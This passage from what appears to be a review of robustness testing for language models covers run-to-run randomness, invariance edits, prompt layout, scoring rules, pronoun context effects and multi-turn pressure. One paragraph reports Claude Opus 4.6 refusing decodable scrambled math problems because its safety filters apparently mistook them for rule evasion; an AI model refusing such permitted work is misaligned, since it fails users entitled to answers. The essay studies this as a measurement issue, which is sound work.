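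| Model | Solved at least once in three tries | Solved all three times | Two identical runs would disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.5% | 68.8% | 16% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 95.9% | 71.2% | 16% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 93.5% | 79.4% | 9% |

An invariance test that compared single runs on these tasks would show a failure rate of 9% to 16% even if the edit had no effect. The rate would probably be lower on short questions with obvious answers.

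Cho and colleagues checked the effect of randomness by running 99,099 failed groups nine more times. Counting the original run, 62% of the groups failed in at least six of the ten runs and 28% failed in all ten. They conclude that randomness is not a major concern. That seems a little generous, since more than a third of the groups failed in half the runs or fewer. They also did not rerun groups that had passed, some of which would presumably have failed on another try.

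Failing every time doesn't prove that a failure is genuine, either. Of the false alarms caused by a bad edit, 46% failed all ten times, compared with 21% of the genuine failures. The faulty edit is the same in every run, so repeating the test cannot remove it.

Random variation makes it hard to interpret *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, a study of seven open models by de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026). They gave the models 19 science and mathematics problems, each in eight versions, including an unedited repeat, a paraphrase, one with the facts reordered and one set in a business. They scored each solution by how closely its text resembled a reference solution, and called a response stable if the edit changed this score by less than 0.05.

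Stability ranged from 27.0% for gpt-oss-20b to 79.6% for Qwen3-30B. De Zarzà and colleagues conclude that larger models tend to be less stable than smaller ones in the same family. But their own figures support this only partly:

| Family | Smaller model, stable responses | Larger model, stable responses |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 79.6% | 69.7% |
| Hermes 4 | 50.7% | 67.1% |
| gpt-oss | 27.0% | 64.5% |

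Each model answered each version once, at a setting that allows considerable randomness. The unedited repeats could have shown how much variation to expect, but the published percentages match counts out of all 152 cases, so they seem to include the repeats instead of correcting for them. The researchers also limited each answer to 1,024 tokens (short pieces of text), which may have cut off answers from models that reason at length. A score based on similar wording can also change when a model gives the same answer in different words. The largest drops came from adding a contrasting scenario, an edit the researchers say does not strictly preserve the meaning.

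Turning off random sampling removes most of the variation. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) does this in a test that swaps names or rewrites "$5" as "5 dollars" in 677 arithmetic problems. It counts a "flip" when a model solves the original but not the edited version. The number of flips doesn't measure harm by itself, because an edit may also turn wrong answers into right ones. A tester should report changes in both directions.

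### Prompts, answer formats and refusals

A sentiment classifier from 2020 took only the text as input, but a large language model also needs instructions, so every result depends on their wording. Cho and colleagues kept the instructions fixed and edited only the text, which makes the comparison fair but limits the results to one prompt per task. Luz de Araujo and Roth found that adding lists of expected behaviors to the instructions can change a model's performance on the tests.

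Layout can matter as much as wording. Romanou and colleagues added spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around multiple-choice questions. The worst of these changes lowered accuracy by an average of 16.5 percentage points for Qwen-8b, an open model, and 1.9 points for Claude Opus 4.5. Across all the edits they tried, a single edit changed the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases.

Some of this apparent sensitivity comes from the program that scores the answers. If its rules accept only the letter "B" and the model writes "The second option is correct," the program marks the answer wrong even though the model chose the right option. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) compared scoring by such rules with scoring by a language model acting as a judge. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, rankings of open models under different prompts had an average correlation of 0.30 with the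 rules and 0.92 with the judge. Well-designed rules gave results similar to the judge's, so a tester doesn't necessarily need a second model.

Refusals also make test results harder to interpret. Golikov and colleagues also rearranged the text of mathematics problems, for example by reversing words or writing in a zigzag, and told the models how to decode it. The accuracy of Claude Opus 4.6 fell by an average of 52%, mostly because it refused to answer. The researchers suspect that its safety filters wrongly flagged the scrambled text as an attempt to get around its rules. A refusal still fails a user who needs an answer, but it isn't evidence of poor mathematical reasoning. Counting refusals and wrong answers separately would distinguish the two problems.

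### Irrelevant edits on models from 2025 and 2026

The results for the most capable commercial models vary widely. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 with keyboard errors. The other rows below come from studies already described. The figure for multiple-choice questions is the average loss from the most harmful word-level edit, such as a typo or extra space, so it overstates the effect of a typical edit.

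| Model | Year | Task and edit | Approximate change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 2025 | Multiple-choice questions, word-level edits | −9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | Multiple-choice questions, word-level edits | −6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2025 | Predicting what a program returns, altered cases | −20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2025 | Predicting what a program returns, altered cases | 0 |
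| GPT-5.4, reasoning on | 2026 | Reasoning and reading questions, keyboard errors | −15 |
| GPT-5.4, highest reasoning setting | 2026 | Competition mathematics, rearranged text | −3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2026 | Competition mathematics, rearranged text | −8 |

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored about 99% on the original programs, but their scores differed widely on the altered test. BERT and RoBERTa showed the same pattern in 2020.

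It is less clear whether reasoning before answering helps. GPT-5.4 lost more accuracy to keyboard errors with reasoning than without it. But when Romanou and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 reason step by step, its average loss from three word-level edits fell slightly, from 2.79 to 2.38 points. The GPT-5.4 difference may also be smaller than it looks, because the test used samples of 100 questions, and a measured accuracy of 90% on that many questions is uncertain by about six points in either direction.

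Paraphrasing had much less effect than typos on most models in *Brittlebench*. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 0.4 points and several open models lost less than one, but GPT-5 lost 5.7. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues suggest that its standardized language may have made some questions easier. Paraphrases written by people might be harder.

*Brittlebench* also estimates how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the edits. Let Y be 1 if the model answers a question correctly and 0 if not, D the question and P the edit:

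Var(Y) = Var<sub>D</sub>(E<sub>P</sub>[Y | D]) + E<sub>D</sub>[Var<sub>P</sub>(Y | D)]

The first term is large if some questions are consistently harder than others, and the second is large if the same question gets right answers under some edits and wrong ones under others. The second term accounts for roughly half of the total variation in most of the open models and over a quarter in the commercial ones. Each model answered each version only once, so this term also includes any random variation, and Romanou and colleagues treat it as an upper limit on the effect of the edits. A model that is right 99% of the time has little total variation, so even a large share of it may involve few questions.

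### When an added sentence changes the answer

Other tests leave a sentence untouched and add text before it. In *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (Kumar, Flint and colleagues, 2026), the model fills a gap with "he" or "she", as in "The technician told the customer BLANK could pay in cash." The gap refers to the customer, whose gender is unknown. The researchers then add a sentence before it: "The technician told the customer she had finished the repair." "She" is the technician, so the added sentence contains no information about the customer's gender.

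The study used 360 templates and five open models released in 2024 and 2025, with at least 200 valid answers from each model in each setting. All five models became more likely to choose "she" after a sentence with a feminine pronoun. Unrelated sentences such as "The sky is blue" had less effect in every model except Llama.

The added sentence also changed the apparent gender bias. Four models' choices correlated with common stereotypes about the people in the sentences, but the correlation mostly weakened or disappeared when the extra sentence was present. A tester who used only isolated sentences would have drawn the wrong conclusion about how these models behave in longer texts.

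Kumar and colleagues then asked whether the models had a fixed preference for each person that the first pronoun merely shifted. They took the two sentences about the same pair of people and used each in turn as the context for the other. Let X₁ and X₂ be the two pronouns, with 1 for feminine and −1 for masculine, let *a* and *b* be the two sentence orders, and let angle brackets mean an average:

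ΔC = |⟨X₁X₂⟩<sub>a</sub> − ⟨X₁X₂⟩<sub>b</sub>| − (|⟨X₁⟩<sub>a</sub> − ⟨X₁⟩<sub>b</sub>| + |⟨X₂⟩<sub>a</sub> − ⟨X₂⟩<sub>b</sub>|)

The first part measures how much the match between the pronouns depends on the order. The part in parentheses subtracts the change in each pronoun separately. If ΔC is above zero, the context has an effect that these separate changes can't explain, and the researchers call the dependence irreducible.

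| Model | Template pairs with irreducible context dependence | Correctly identified whom the gap refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 19% | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22% | 58% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27% | 62% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 39% | 74% |
| Phi-4 | 52% | 74% |

The last column comes from a separate check in which the model chose between the two people. Guessing would be right half the time, so some of these models still fail the kind of simple coreference test that BERT failed in 2020. A model that misidentifies the gap as referring to the technician would reasonably repeat the technician's pronoun. But this can't explain the whole pattern, because the two models that did best on the check had the most context dependence.

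The percentages also depend on the prompt. For gpt-oss-20b, over a quarter of the pairs showed the effect when the prompt listed the masculine pronoun first, but only 3% did when it listed the feminine one first. The table counts a pair if either order showed the effect. Randomness seems a less likely explanation. The pairs that showed the effect in gpt-oss-20b overlapped heavily across three randomness settings, although more pairs showed it at higher settings.

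The changes also may not all be mistakes. Neither pronoun is wrong, and the models could not choose "they". The first sentence might influence people too, but the study did not compare the models with people. The results are better evidence that bias scores from isolated sentences are unstable than that the models reason badly about gender.

### Longer inputs and multi-step work

The evidence suggests that simple labeled cases now find few failures in large models, so further testing with them mostly measures typos and formatting. The support is weaker for invariance tests, given how much GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 lost on them. This conclusion doesn't apply to small models, which companies use because they are cheap.

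Another view is that the instability has moved to longer inputs and multi-step work. Golikov and colleagues tested this by putting several unrelated mathematics problems in one prompt and scoring only the last. All the open models, from 7 to 120 billion parameters, did worse on that problem than when they saw it alone. In the models the researchers could inspect internally, 10% to 16.5% of the attention in the middle and late layers still went to the earlier problems. This is consistent with their explanation that earlier reasoning interferes, but doesn't prove it. The commercial models held up better, but the researchers tested them with only four problems at a time.

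Newer commercial models can be unstable over several turns of conversation. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) introduced misleading turns, including some that confused correlation with causation and others that used pressure from an authority. Claude Opus 5's scores fell by about 2 points in one setting and by 61 in another. Because these turns push the model toward a wrong answer, the drops measure resistance to misleading arguments more than stability under irrelevant edits.

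The second view therefore seems plausible for open models and less certain for the best commercial ones. Random variation also has more chances to affect the result in longer tasks, so a tester needs to run the unedited task several times before attributing a different result to an edit.
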